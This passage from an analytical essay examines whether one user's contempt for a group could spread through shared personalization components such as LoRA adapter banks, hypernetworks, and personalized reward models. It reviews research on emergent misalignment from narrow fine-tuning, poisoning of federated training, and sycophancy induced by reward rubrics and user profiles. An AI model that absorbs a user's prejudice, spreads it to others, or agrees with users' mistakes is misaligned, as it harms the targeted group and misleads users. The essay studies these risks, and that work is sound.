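Most of these experiments avoid the problem by testing on people whose data wasn't used in the shared training. The same would be true of Martin if he signed up after the company had built its bank. Other users' data would shape his adapter, but his own data wouldn't affect theirs. However, Li and colleagues, who designed MTA, warn that a fixed bank may become obsolete as users' interests change. The company would probably rebuild it now and then, and the next version could draw on a year of Martin's conversations.

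| Design | Where Martin's history could enter | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| OPPU | The task adapter, if the company trains it on all users | Everyone who uses the assistant for that task |
| Profile-to-PEFT | The hypernetwork's weights | People whose profiles resemble his |
| MTA | His own adapter, if he becomes an anchor | New users whose histories are closest to his |
| PLUME, LatentPersonal | The shared A and B | Anyone whose numbers turn up the relevant directions |
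| LINEUP | The factor bank and correction maps | Anyone whose history and question select the relevant factor |

The contempt has to be in the training data, and training also has to store it in a shared component. A few dozen conversations from one man would hardly change a bank trained on thousands of people. But if one customer in a hundred sneers at the same group, a factor that expresses the sneer would improve predictions for all those customers. With MTA, one user can be enough, because it adds the whole adapter of the most active user in each cluster to the bank. After a year, Martin could well be the most active user in his cluster.

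The system then has to select that component for somebody else. MTA and LINEUP match people by the text of their histories, and LINEUP does so by averaging the numerical codes of the words. That average probably reflects the topics people write about better than their opinions of them. A woman who belongs to the group Martin despises, and who often asks her assistant about its festivals or its legal troubles, could look more like Martin than a bigot who never raises the subject. She could then receive his adapter, even though it would suit her especially badly.

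Finally, the contempt has to persist when the adapter is merged with other people's. The closest evidence comes from *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026), which used LoRA adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice that had made two models broadly misaligned. Merging the medical adapter in equal parts with a harmless one left about 1% of the original rate of broad misalignment. Merging the medical and financial adapters with each other left 95% in one model and 92% in the other.

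The choice of partner therefore matters a great deal, and MTA chooses partners for their similarity to the user. Two anchors that both resemble the user probably resemble each other, so they are more likely than a random pair to share a fault.

Zhou and Rodolà also found that broad misalignment faded before the narrow behaviour that the adapter had been trained on. In a mixture with 40% of a harmless adapter, one model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. If the same holds for Martin's adapter, merging it with a milder person's would remove any general hostility first and leave the sneer at the group, and a company that tested the merged adapter with general questions would find nothing wrong. But the misaligned adapters in the study were trained on wholly harmful data, and the researchers scaled each pair to equal strength. Without the scaling, one strongly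 aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm when it made up only a tenth of the mixture.

Some systems train the shared model on users' own devices. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), each device keeps a private adapter and sends back only changes to the shared base. According to the paper's ethics statement, a private adapter could hold harmful preferences that averaging across users would have moderated. Since the server can't inspect the adapters, a participant could also corrupt the shared base and hide the purpose in a private adapter. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that a minority of malicious participants in joint training can make the resulting model refuse a chosen topic for everyone. Martin isn't attacking anyone, so for his case that result shows only that some participants' updates can change the model for everyone.

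Sharing could also help a company contain Martin. The company could build its bank from users it has vetted, then test 32 factors instead of a million private adapters. Sui and colleagues mention this kind of targeted auditing as an advantage of their design. If no factor expresses contempt, the system can't select one based on Martin's history. It is harder to be sure that the eight-number correction is safe, because the base model can already write contemptuous text and a small change in the right direction might be enough to bring it out.

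Nobody appears to have measured whether an ordinary user's values spread to other users in any of these systems. The studies score tags, ratings and resemblance to what a user wrote or preferred, and none of those scores would show whether one user's contempt had appeared in another user's assistant. Where the studies discuss prejudice, they discuss it in the user's own assistant. Tan and colleagues, for example, warn that their hypernetwork will encode the prejudices in a person's history into that person's adapter and may create an echo chamber.

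The missing experiment is to train the shared component twice, once with a set of users who hold Martin's view and once without them, and then ask everyone else's assistants about the group. A hypernetwork can train in seven and a half hours, so training time is no great obstacle.

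## Personalized reward models and user embeddings

A company can also put Martin's taste in a personalized reward model, which scores the responses to him, instead of in the model that writes them. Martin never sees the scores, so the reward model may seem a safer place for his contempt than an adapter. Whether it is safer depends on how accurately the scores can represent a value as narrow as his, and on how the company uses them.

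### Three ways to score responses for one person

The most direct design is a separate reward model for each user. The company collects Martin's choices, each of which consists of a prompt x, the response he preferred, y⁺, and the response he rejected, y⁻. It then looks for the reward model r that maximizes this sum over his choices alone:

Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the choice he made. With enough choices, this design can represent almost any taste, because nobody else's data affects the fit. But Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, say this usually requires thousands of data points per user, and few people rate that many responses.

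The other two designs get by with fewer choices because users share most of the model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train one reward model for everybody and give it an extra input, z, a short list of numbers that represents the user. Nobody observes z directly. A second network, the encoder, infers it from a few choices by the same person, and produces a probability distribution over possible values, q(z | choices), instead of a single best guess. Training maximizes the average of

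log P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | z) − KL(q(z | choices), p(z))

The first term is high when z makes the person's choices likely. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Because p(z) is the same for everyone, this term penalizes any z that sets a user apart, though better predictions can outweigh the penalty.

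Variational Preference Learning (VPL) needs only several of Martin's choices, not his age or politics. The width of q also shows how uncertain the system's estimate of him is, so the company can ask the question whose answer would reduce that uncertainty most. Poddar and colleagues report that VPL's rewards are 10–25% more accurate than those of earlier methods on language tasks with conflicting preferences.

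The third design replaces the encoder with a weighted sum. In the version by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, a shared network gives each response B scores instead of one, and the user's weights combine them:

score for user u = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y)

The scores R₁ to R_B are the basis, and each corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation of responses. All users share the basis, and only the weights are specific to Martin. The company fits the basis and the weights on the choices of existing users. For a new user, it freezes the basis and fits only that person's weights.

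LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, so if one user likes something that another dislikes, the basis needs two opposite scores to represent them both. PReF, proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues, allows negative weights and penalizes the sum of their squares to keep them small. It estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions that ask which of two responses they prefer, and chooses each pair to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In a test, real users preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

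If Martin's choices help train the encoder or the basis, the two shared designs have the same isolation risk as the factor banks and hypernetworks that produce adapters.

### What users have in common

Most of Martin's preferences are ordinary. Like nearly everyone else, he wants correct formulas and recipes that work. A single list of weights mixes these common preferences with the ones that set him apart. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate them by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

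w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and δ_u is how user u differs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for everyone, so comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the personal parts contribute.

The personal parts of the new method did not measurably improve its predictions. One test used 200 users from Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. An existing reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices. The new method did three percentage points better, but removing all the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users, fitting a personal part to five choices made predictions about a point less accurate than using the population's weights alone, and fitting it to fifty choices still brought no gain. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations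 about values with participants from 75 countries, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than the direction of another user picked at random.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. For artificial users built with known, conflicting tastes, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for the best single direction. When the researchers planted a preference in the real PRISM data by dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only about 15 comparisons per user. The real datasets could still contain weaker preferences, or preferences in a form the method can't represent. All the tests also used one reward model's internal representations, and a different model might separate people better.

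Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the released code that affected LoRe's published results. The code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could tell which was preferred from the punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. LoRe's creators agreed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their figures, so the published accuracies don't show how well the method personalizes.

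Results were similarly modest on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs a response that meets a particular user's stated needs with one that deliberately ignores them. VPL picked the right one 58–67% of the time. The best result, 72–76%, came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received no information about the user. Gemini could do this well partly because the responses that ignored the user's needs were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and gave the others more than 4.9. The comparison puts VPL at a disadvantage because the data contained only one question per user.

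These findings may only partly reassure a company that worries about Martin. If the personal part of a reward model does almost nothing, it can't do much harm, but his contempt is probably easier to detect than most tastes, because he is consistent about it and most users have the opposite preference. That makes him more like the planted groups than like a typical participant, although the planted preference affected every comparison and his contempt affects only a few dozen.

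### When the basis has no place for a narrow value

A shared basis works well only if it can represent what each user wants. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for this kind of model, but it assumes that each user's true reward is a weighted combination of the shared features. A value as specific as Martin's may violate that assumption.

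Suppose the company's basis has two scores, one for brevity and one for tolerance of harm in general. The harm score is 1 for a response that insults people or recommends something dangerous and 0 for any other response. Neither score specifically measures contempt for the group Martin despises. In 40 of his ratings, Martin compares a sneer at that group with a neutral response of the same length, and he picks the sneer 36 times.

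In these forty pairs, the two responses differ by 1 in tolerance of harm and not at all in brevity, so only the harm weight can explain Martin's choices. Its best-fitting value is ln(36/4), or about 2.2. With this weight, the model correctly predicts that he will pick a sneer at the group 90% of the time. But it makes the same prediction for every other harmful response, including an insult to a different group or a recipe for undercooked chicken, which he would choose only 10% of the time.

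His year of ordinary ratings doesn't correct this. When he compares two spreadsheet formulas, both responses are harmless, so the harm weight cancels out and stays at 2.2 however many formulas he rates. Only comparisons that involve other kinds of harm can show that he dislikes them.

Suppose the company adds ten such comparisons, and he picks the harmful response once. He has then chosen the harmful response in 37 of 50 pairs, so the best weight falls to ln(37/13), or about 1.05. The model now predicts a 74% chance that he picks the harmful response in either kind of comparison, which understates his contempt for the group and still greatly overstates his liking for other harmful responses.

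A third score, for contempt towards that particular group, would let the model represent Martin correctly. But a sneer at the group scores 1 on both the new score and the general one, so his original forty ratings determine only the sum of the two weights. A penalty on squared weights, like PReF's, splits that sum evenly, with 1.1 on each. The model would still predict that Martin prefers harmful responses on other subjects 75% of the time. It gets both predictions right only when the basis includes the narrow score and his ratings cover other harms.

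| Basis | Martin's informative ratings | Harm weight | Group weight | Predicted choice of a sneer at the group | Predicted choice of other harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, harm | 40 about the group | 2.2 | none | 90% | 90% |
| Brevity, harm | The same 40 and 10 about other harms | 1.05 | none | 74% | 74% |
| Brevity, harm, group | 40 about the group | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 75% |
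| Brevity, harm, group | The same 40 and 10 about other harms | −2.2 | 4.4 | 90% | 10% |

The last row also needs a negative weight, which LoRe allows only in the roundabout form of an extra, opposite score.

This example shows how a small user embedding can broaden a value. Two or three numbers can't describe an unusual opinion in detail, so the fit uses the closest description available, which may be much more general. Like a low adapter rank, a small embedding limits what the personal part can express but not how many topics it affects.

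Real bases are less crude than this one, and a score can depend on the prompt in complicated ways. Still, some evidence suggests that the directions in these bases are coarse. When Eldagla and colleagues located named concepts inside their reward model, the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. This evidence is weak because the directions depended partly on which AI model had written the sample texts. When the texts came from two different models, the directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67.

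Looking for a "contempt" score among the basis scores won't reliably reveal the problem either. If weights can be negative, a company can replace the basis scores with mixtures of one another and adjust each user's weights to match without changing any prediction, so an individual basis score has no fixed meaning. The company would have to examine Martin's combined score, for example by testing it on harmful responses that have nothing to do with the group.

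### Agreement as another explanation

Martin's ratings also fit a preference for agreement, since every sneering response he liked agreed with him and every response he disliked objected to something he had said. If the basis contains a score for agreement, some of his weight could go there, and the system would then favour responses that accept his mistakes about tax or medicine. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

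In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for three possible causes of inappropriate agreement with users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or caution, because agreeing with a true statement is not wrong.

The first possible cause was human ratings. An AI grader measured how far responses in three public datasets endorsed the user's claims. In most comparisons the effect was small. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of that preference was reasonable, since many of the claims were valid. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, but −2.3 points in Community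 Alignment. Training on ratings therefore doesn't always make a model flatter users, and the result depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge. The preference for agreement was stronger among users who seemed closed to disagreement, like Martin, who gives a thumbs-down to objections.

The second was the written instructions that tell an AI judge how to score responses during training. The researchers picked 20 pleasant-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had an AI model write one set of scoring rules that favoured it and another that favoured its opposite. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of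 the time with rules that favoured the values and 36.9% with rules that favoured their opposites. The difference was in this direction for all 20 values, and grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

Telling a model about the user had the largest effect. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic text, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of a user embedding, but it shows that information about a person can make a model defer to that person without any change to its weights.

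The training result is the most worrying one for Martin. A score meant to express something likeable also rewarded agreement, and the model learned to agree more when trained on it. A personal reward fitted to Martin's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also mix the two, with no written description for a reviewer to read.

### What individual reward models lost

A separate reward model avoids the limits of a shared basis, but fitting it to one person can damage what it learned before. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The methods included a single reward model for everyone, separate models for each user, VPL, and Personalized RM, which learns a user embedding jointly with the shared reward. Personalized RM was the most accurate on every dataset and beat the separate models by up to 6%. Where users disagreed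 strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%.

The three datasets differ a good deal:

| Dataset | Where the preferences come from | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style | 6 | 100% |
| TL;DR | Human ratings of summaries of Reddit posts | 5 | 49% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models that stand in for people | 8 | 87% |

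Separate models were the best at preserving unusual users' preferences. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single reward model failed for this user, Personalized RM did somewhat better, and a separate model preserved the user's preferences. That would benefit someone with rare but harmless tastes, but it would also preserve Martin's contempt.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether personalizing a reward model makes it worse at other things, an effect they call the "personalization tax". They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it separately on each user's preferences. They then tested the fine-tuned models on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model has to score a good response above a bad one. On the two synthetic datasets, the models became much better at predicting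 their user's choices but worse at safety and reasoning, with losses of up to 20%. On TL;DR, neither their predictions of the user's choices nor their safety and reasoning scores changed much.

The loss on P-SOUPS suggests that a reward model can lose narrowness even when the user has no objectionable values. The P-SOUPS users didn't want anything harmful. They differed over how expert, informative and stylish a response should be, yet fitting a model to those tastes made it worse at recognizing unsafe responses. The fine-tuning probably overwrote some of what the model had learned about safety. Luo and colleagues warn that something similar can happen when developers fine-tune an assistant on benign personal data.

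The losses appeared only on synthetic data, where simulated users are perfectly consistent and, in P-SOUPS, disagree about everything. Real people agree more and change their minds. The five raters in TL;DR agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, which left little for a personal model to learn and may be why no losses appeared there. More importantly, the researchers tested reward models, not the policies that write responses. A reward model that sometimes prefers an unsafe response harms Martin only if the system produces such a response and gives it to him, and how likely that is depends on how the company uses the scores.

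### Filtering responses or training on the scores

In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n responses from a frozen policy and picks the one with the highest personal score for Martin. This limits how much the scores can change the output, however bad they are.

The system can show Martin only one of the n responses that the policy generated, so filtering can make a response at most n times as likely as before. If n is 16 and the frozen policy puts a sneer in one recipe in a thousand, a reward model that always favours sneers can raise that rate to at most 16 in a thousand.

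The limit on total drift uses the KL divergence. Here it is the average, over the responses that the filtered system gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely filtering has made each one. For best-of-n it satisfies

KL(filtered system, frozen policy) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the policy's possible responses to a prompt that have a lower personal score than a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, values near u are n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over best-of-n responses. The average of ln u for these responses is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Ties between scores can only make it smaller.

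For n = 16, the limit is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), which corresponds to a typical response becoming about six times as likely. Doubling n to 32 raises the limit only to about 2.5 nats. The formula doesn't include the reward model's scores, so the limit holds even for a model that is as wrong about Martin as the one in the example.

However, limiting how far the policy drifts does not limit harm. If the frozen policy would sneer in one response out of ten when Martin goads it about the group, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 responses contains a sneer, and choosing by a score that favours sneers will select it. Filtering therefore has most effect where the policy already misbehaves fairly often. This probably helps keep the effect narrow, because an ordinary assistant is more likely to sneer when a user invites it to than when he asks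 for a soup recipe. Careless advice may be a greater danger than sneering, since a policy can produce it by accident on any topic. The limit also applies to each response separately, so the total drift over a conversation of twenty responses can reach about 37 nats.

Isolation and reversibility depend only on the reward model when personalization is done by filtering, and the company can turn personalization off by showing the first response instead of the highest-scoring one. PReF also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the methods it draws on can steer a response while it is being generated. The best-of-n formula doesn't cover this steering.

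Training a policy on the scores is different. Developers commonly maximize

average personal score − β × KL(new policy, frozen policy)

where β sets the price of moving away from the original model. The penalty discourages drift, but no ceiling holds regardless of the scores. The amount of drift depends on β, on how large the scores are and on how long training continues. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the scores can vary widely from user to user. With the same β, a user whose scores are ten times as large would pull the policy much harder, so they rescale the scores before training.

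Training also creates new weights that can produce responses the frozen policy would almost never have written. If those weights are in Martin's own adapter, the company can still delete them. VPL trains a single policy that takes z as an input, so everyone's preferences shape the same weights, and z determines which preferences the policy follows. LoRe suggests training one policy for each basis score and combining the policies according to the user's weights on those scores. With the basis in the example, the company would have to train a policy to be as tolerant of harm as possible and keep it available for every user whose weights include it.

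Ma and colleagues used the scores for both filtering and training, and found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting responses better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did. But they measured quality by how well the responses met a user's needs, not whether they were safe. Nobody has yet taken the individual reward models that lost accuracy on safety, used them for both filtering and training, and compared how far the resulting safety problems extend.

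### A personal reward under a shared limit

A company could let Martin have his own reward but stop it from overriding everyone's safety. It would maximize his score subject to a cap on a cost that is the same for all users:

maximize E[Σ r_user] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ ζ

Here r_user is Martin's personal reward, c is the common cost of each action, and ζ is the most cost that the company or user will accept. E is the average over what the policy might do, and the sums run over the steps of a task or conversation. This formalizes personalization within bounds, which Kirk and colleagues defend.

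In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to learn a penalty for unsafe behavior from the choices of many people who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. They assume that each person's reward is a personal part plus a shared penalty of −K for anything unsafe. If K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward, where L is the number of steps, every user prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one, whatever their personal tastes. A single reward model trained on enough of their choices will then also rank safe courses of action above unsafe ones.

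That single model also learns personal tastes, and if one type of user supplies most of the data, the model's rankings can end up matching that type's entirely. Lin and Brown therefore use VPL to learn a range of behaviours that the crowd approves of, and train a second policy to choose among them for a new task. In six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without breaking a speed limit, this cut safety violations to 2–3% of those of a policy that pursued only the task. It still earned over 90% of the reward of a method with access to the true safety cost.

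The evidence from language is much more limited. In a toy test with a single prompt about pets, the system chose between two ready-made responses, some of which encouraged cruelty to animals. The share of harmful choices fell from 24% to zero, while the task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75. Two simulated users supplied all the preferences, and both always preferred the safe response. Martin wouldn't have preferred the safe response if the harmful one had been a sneer at the group he despises.

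Including Martin also weakens the shared limit. When users agree on what should be limited but tolerate different amounts of it, their choices together rule out only what even the most permissive user rejects. In Lin and Brown's notation, the shared limit is the largest ζ of any user. If 99 people accept no insults in a conversation and Martin accepts five, the hundred agree only that six is too many. A limit learned from that consensus can't restrain Martin, so the company would have to set a lower one itself.

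The cap also applies to a total or an average, so the cost can be concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose the company allows one insult per hundred responses. Martin asks mostly about spreadsheets and recipes, and those harmless responses would let his assistant insult the group more often in the few conversations about it without exceeding the cap. Combining behaviours can also break a cap. Lin and Brown give the example of two policies that each incur a cost of 1, one at the first step and the other at the second. Both stay within a cap of 1, but a system that switches between them at the wrong moment incurs 2. A company that filters responses can avoid both problems by discarding every response above a fixed cost before ranking the rest by Martin's score.

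Even a strict rule applied to each response catches only what the cost measures. If most of the crowd shares a prejudice or doesn't notice a polite insult, their choices will assign no cost to that prejudice or insult. The members of the despised group may be too few to change that. Lin and Brown acknowledge that a real crowd may have no consensus on safety, and found that random errors in the crowd's choices led to more violations.

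A cap on harm also doesn't stop a value from spreading to unrelated topics. If Martin's contempt spread to every response, the assistant would be curt and faintly scornful about soup, spreadsheets and everything else, yet it could stay within the cap because it might never say anything that a safety cost would count.

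## Whether a smaller adapter has a smaller effect

A cap on harm doesn't stop a faint scorn from spreading to every topic, so a company might try to limit the spread by giving Martin the smallest adapter it can train. This would help only if a small change to the weights made a small or local change in behaviour, which is the third premise of the argument for containment.

### What one direction can reach

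In a layer 5,000 numbers wide, a weight matrix that turns one list of 5,000 numbers into another for each token (a word or part of a word) has 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million weights. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a LoRA adapter of rank r has r(d + k) numbers for a matrix with d rows and k columns. At rank one, that is 10,000 numbers, or 0.04% as many as the matrix has.

With a rank-one adapter, the output for one token is

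W′x = Wx + α(A·x)B

Here x is the token's list of numbers, and A·x is the single number that scales B.

The same formula applies to every token. The lists for different tokens usually have much in common, and training can produce an A that points along the part they share. If A·x is then about 10 for every token, the adapter adds nearly the same push to "soup", "spreadsheet" and "landlord". Training could also produce an A that gives 10 in passages about the group Martin despises and 0 everywhere else. Both adapters have rank one and 10,000 numbers, but the first affects everything he asks.

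Rank doesn't limit strength either. Doubling every number in B doubles the push and leaves the rank at one. A rank-one change also puts all of its energy (the sum of its squared numbers) into a single direction. A random change to all 25 million weights with the same total energy spreads it over 5,000 directions, and its strongest direction pushes about 2/√5,000, or one thirty-fifth, as hard. The gap is smaller in practice because real fine-tuning isn't random.

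Researchers often increase the scaling factor to make small adapters work. Rao and colleagues set α to 256 for a single rank-one adapter and to 64 for a rank-32 adapter attached throughout the model. Under the standard formula, which divides α by the rank, the smaller adapter's output is multiplied by 256 and the larger one's by 2.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter far smaller than a rank-one adapter. The method keeps the main directions of each weight matrix fixed, trains a few numbers that recombine them, and shares those numbers across many matrices. Training thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes, raised a seven-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a test of maths word problems from 76% to 91%. Some of that gain may come from presenting answers in the expected form, since another table in the paper puts the untrained model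 at 88%. Even so, thirteen numbers were enough to bring out an ability that the model largely had already.

The training method mattered a great deal. When the model learned by imitating written solutions instead of through reinforcement learning, it scored only 83% with the same thirteen numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model absorb every detail of the text, relevant or not, while a reward indicates which details matter. A company that trained Martin's adapter on the scores of a personalized reward model would be using reinforcement learning, the method with which tiny adapters achieve the most.

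### Misalignment at rank one

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that training often finds an A with a broad effect, which none of the above establishes. According to Kaczér and colleagues, earlier teams consistently produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, using rank-one adapters in only a few layers.

Rao and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained their single rank-one adapter on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Every 25 training steps, they asked the model each of the eight standard questions 50 times. Misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

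Rao and colleagues then continued training on sound advice about the same financial questions. The misalignment seemed to disappear after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. Wang and colleagues had also found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned model. But Rao and colleagues noticed that their sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

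The length of the training answers therefore had a large effect on whether misalignment appeared, even though length has nothing to do with morals or money. This makes any single misalignment rate less trustworthy, including the rates used to compare adapters of different ranks. A company that tried to fix Martin's adapter by briefly training it on polite answers could also mistake a change in answer length for a fix.

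In *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, a conference poster, Kaczér, Karimi and colleagues reported a second replication, using a different family of models. They trained adapters on insecure code for Olmo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model. The original model gave no misaligned answers, but 6.7% of answers were misaligned with an insecure-code adapter and 2.0% with a secure-code adapter. They varied the rank and found that rank one was enough to cause the misalignment.

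They also took the weight changes learned from insecure code and subtracted those learned from secure code, which should remove whatever both kinds of training teach about writing code. A model given only the difference was still misaligned. They take this to mean that training strengthened something generally misaligned and didn't just make the model forget its assistant training.

The results for the smaller Olmo model, which has seven billion weights, give little support to the idea that adapters are either safer or more dangerous than full fine-tuning. With an adapter, 1.90% of responses were misaligned, compared with 1.87% with full fine-tuning. But two thirds of the fully fine-tuned model's responses were incoherent. Among coherent responses, about 2.3% were misaligned with an adapter and 5.6% with full fine-tuning, which makes full fine-tuning look worse.

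### From rank 1 to rank 64

Drake and Eberstadt tested the effect of rank more directly by training adapters of four ranks on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the base model. They collected 800 answers to the eight questions from each adapter.

| Rank | Misaligned share of all responses | Misaligned share of coherent prose | Coherent share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
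| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Misalignment fell with every increase in rank, the opposite of what the third premise implies. With full fine-tuning, 0.1% of responses were misaligned in the main run and 0.3% across four more runs.

The thinnest adapter, at rank one, also fit its training examples less closely than the rank-64 adapter. Its training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts those examples, ended at 0.198, compared with 0.145 at rank 64. The difference in how often the two wrote insecure code, 1.4% of cases at rank one and 5.4% at rank 64, is misleading. Those figures appear to come from answers to the eight everyday questions, which don't call for code, and the rank-one adapter seldom answered them in code. When it did write coherent code, 10.3% was insecure, almost the same as the 10.2% at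 rank 64.

The effects of full fine-tuning also spread beyond programming. The fully fine-tuned model responded with code to 702 of the 800 everyday questions, including ones about dinner parties and marriage. These responses weren't malicious, but Drake and Eberstadt used a gentler training run to check whether the code was hiding misalignment. That run left 429 coherent prose answers, of which seven were misaligned.

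They compared ranks using only one adapter each, trained with one seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). At rank 32, they also compared five seeds with the same data and settings, and the misalignment rate ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%. The drops from rank 1 to rank 8 and from rank 8 to rank 32 are each smaller than that range. Only the difference between the lowest and highest ranks is large enough to be hard to explain by chance.

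The pattern also didn't appear in smaller models from the same family, with 7 and 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank. Rao and colleagues got strong misalignment at 14 billion weights with a rank-one adapter, but they trained on financial advice. The dataset can therefore determine whether a model becomes misaligned, whatever the adapter's size.

The results for bad medical advice support the same point. Training on it left 25% to 28% of responses misaligned with a rank-32 adapter and about 22% with full fine-tuning, while good medical advice gave 1% or less with both methods. The advantage of full fine-tuning therefore held for insecure code but mostly disappeared for medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt didn't try other ranks with the medical data, but they did use full fine-tuning on two more kinds of bad advice. Extreme sports advice, rated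 separately as the most openly harmful of all the datasets, produced only 6.4% misaligned responses, and risky financial advice produced 13.9%.

Martin's data expresses contempt as openly as the medical data gives bad advice. If training on his data had the same effect, neither a larger adapter nor full fine-tuning would stop the contempt from spreading. But contemptuous remarks may spread differently from dangerous instructions.

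### A peak near rank 50

An earlier and larger test of rank gave a different result. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) tested adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each, on the same insecure code. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a version of Qwen specialized for programming. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50, and then fell, even though higher ranks always fitted the insecure code better.

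Cundy expected this pattern, in which adapters of intermediate size have the largest effect. A very small adapter can hardly learn anything, and a very large one can learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, without changing the model's general character. An adapter in between can learn enough to change that character but not enough to keep the skill separate.

Both studies found that misalignment falls at high ranks, but their results differ at the lowest ranks. Cundy's evidence is weak in several ways, which the write-up acknowledges. Only around 2% of responses were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions, one about making a quick buck and one about the model's wish. Other questions showed different patterns. Above rank 192, Cundy had to store the model's weights at lower precision to fit them in memory. Higher-rank models also answered in code more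 often, and the judge tended to mark those answers as incoherent, which excluded them from the count.

Another likely reason for the disagreement is that how much an adapter learns also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Drake and Eberstadt later trained adapters of ranks 1 and 64 at three learning rates. They had predicted that the rank-1 adapter would be more misaligned at all three, but at the lowest rate it learned nothing and gave no misaligned responses, while 5.1% of the rank-64 adapter's responses were misaligned.

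Arranging their six runs by final training loss, from the loosest fit to the closest, produces a peak much like Cundy's:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 1.7% |

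Misalignment rises while the adapter learns the task and falls as it fits the task more closely. Drake and Eberstadt call this a dose effect of rank and learning rate. If Cundy's lowest-rank adapters were still near the top of this table, and the low-rank adapters in the first ladder had already reached the peak, the two studies would cover different parts of the same curve.

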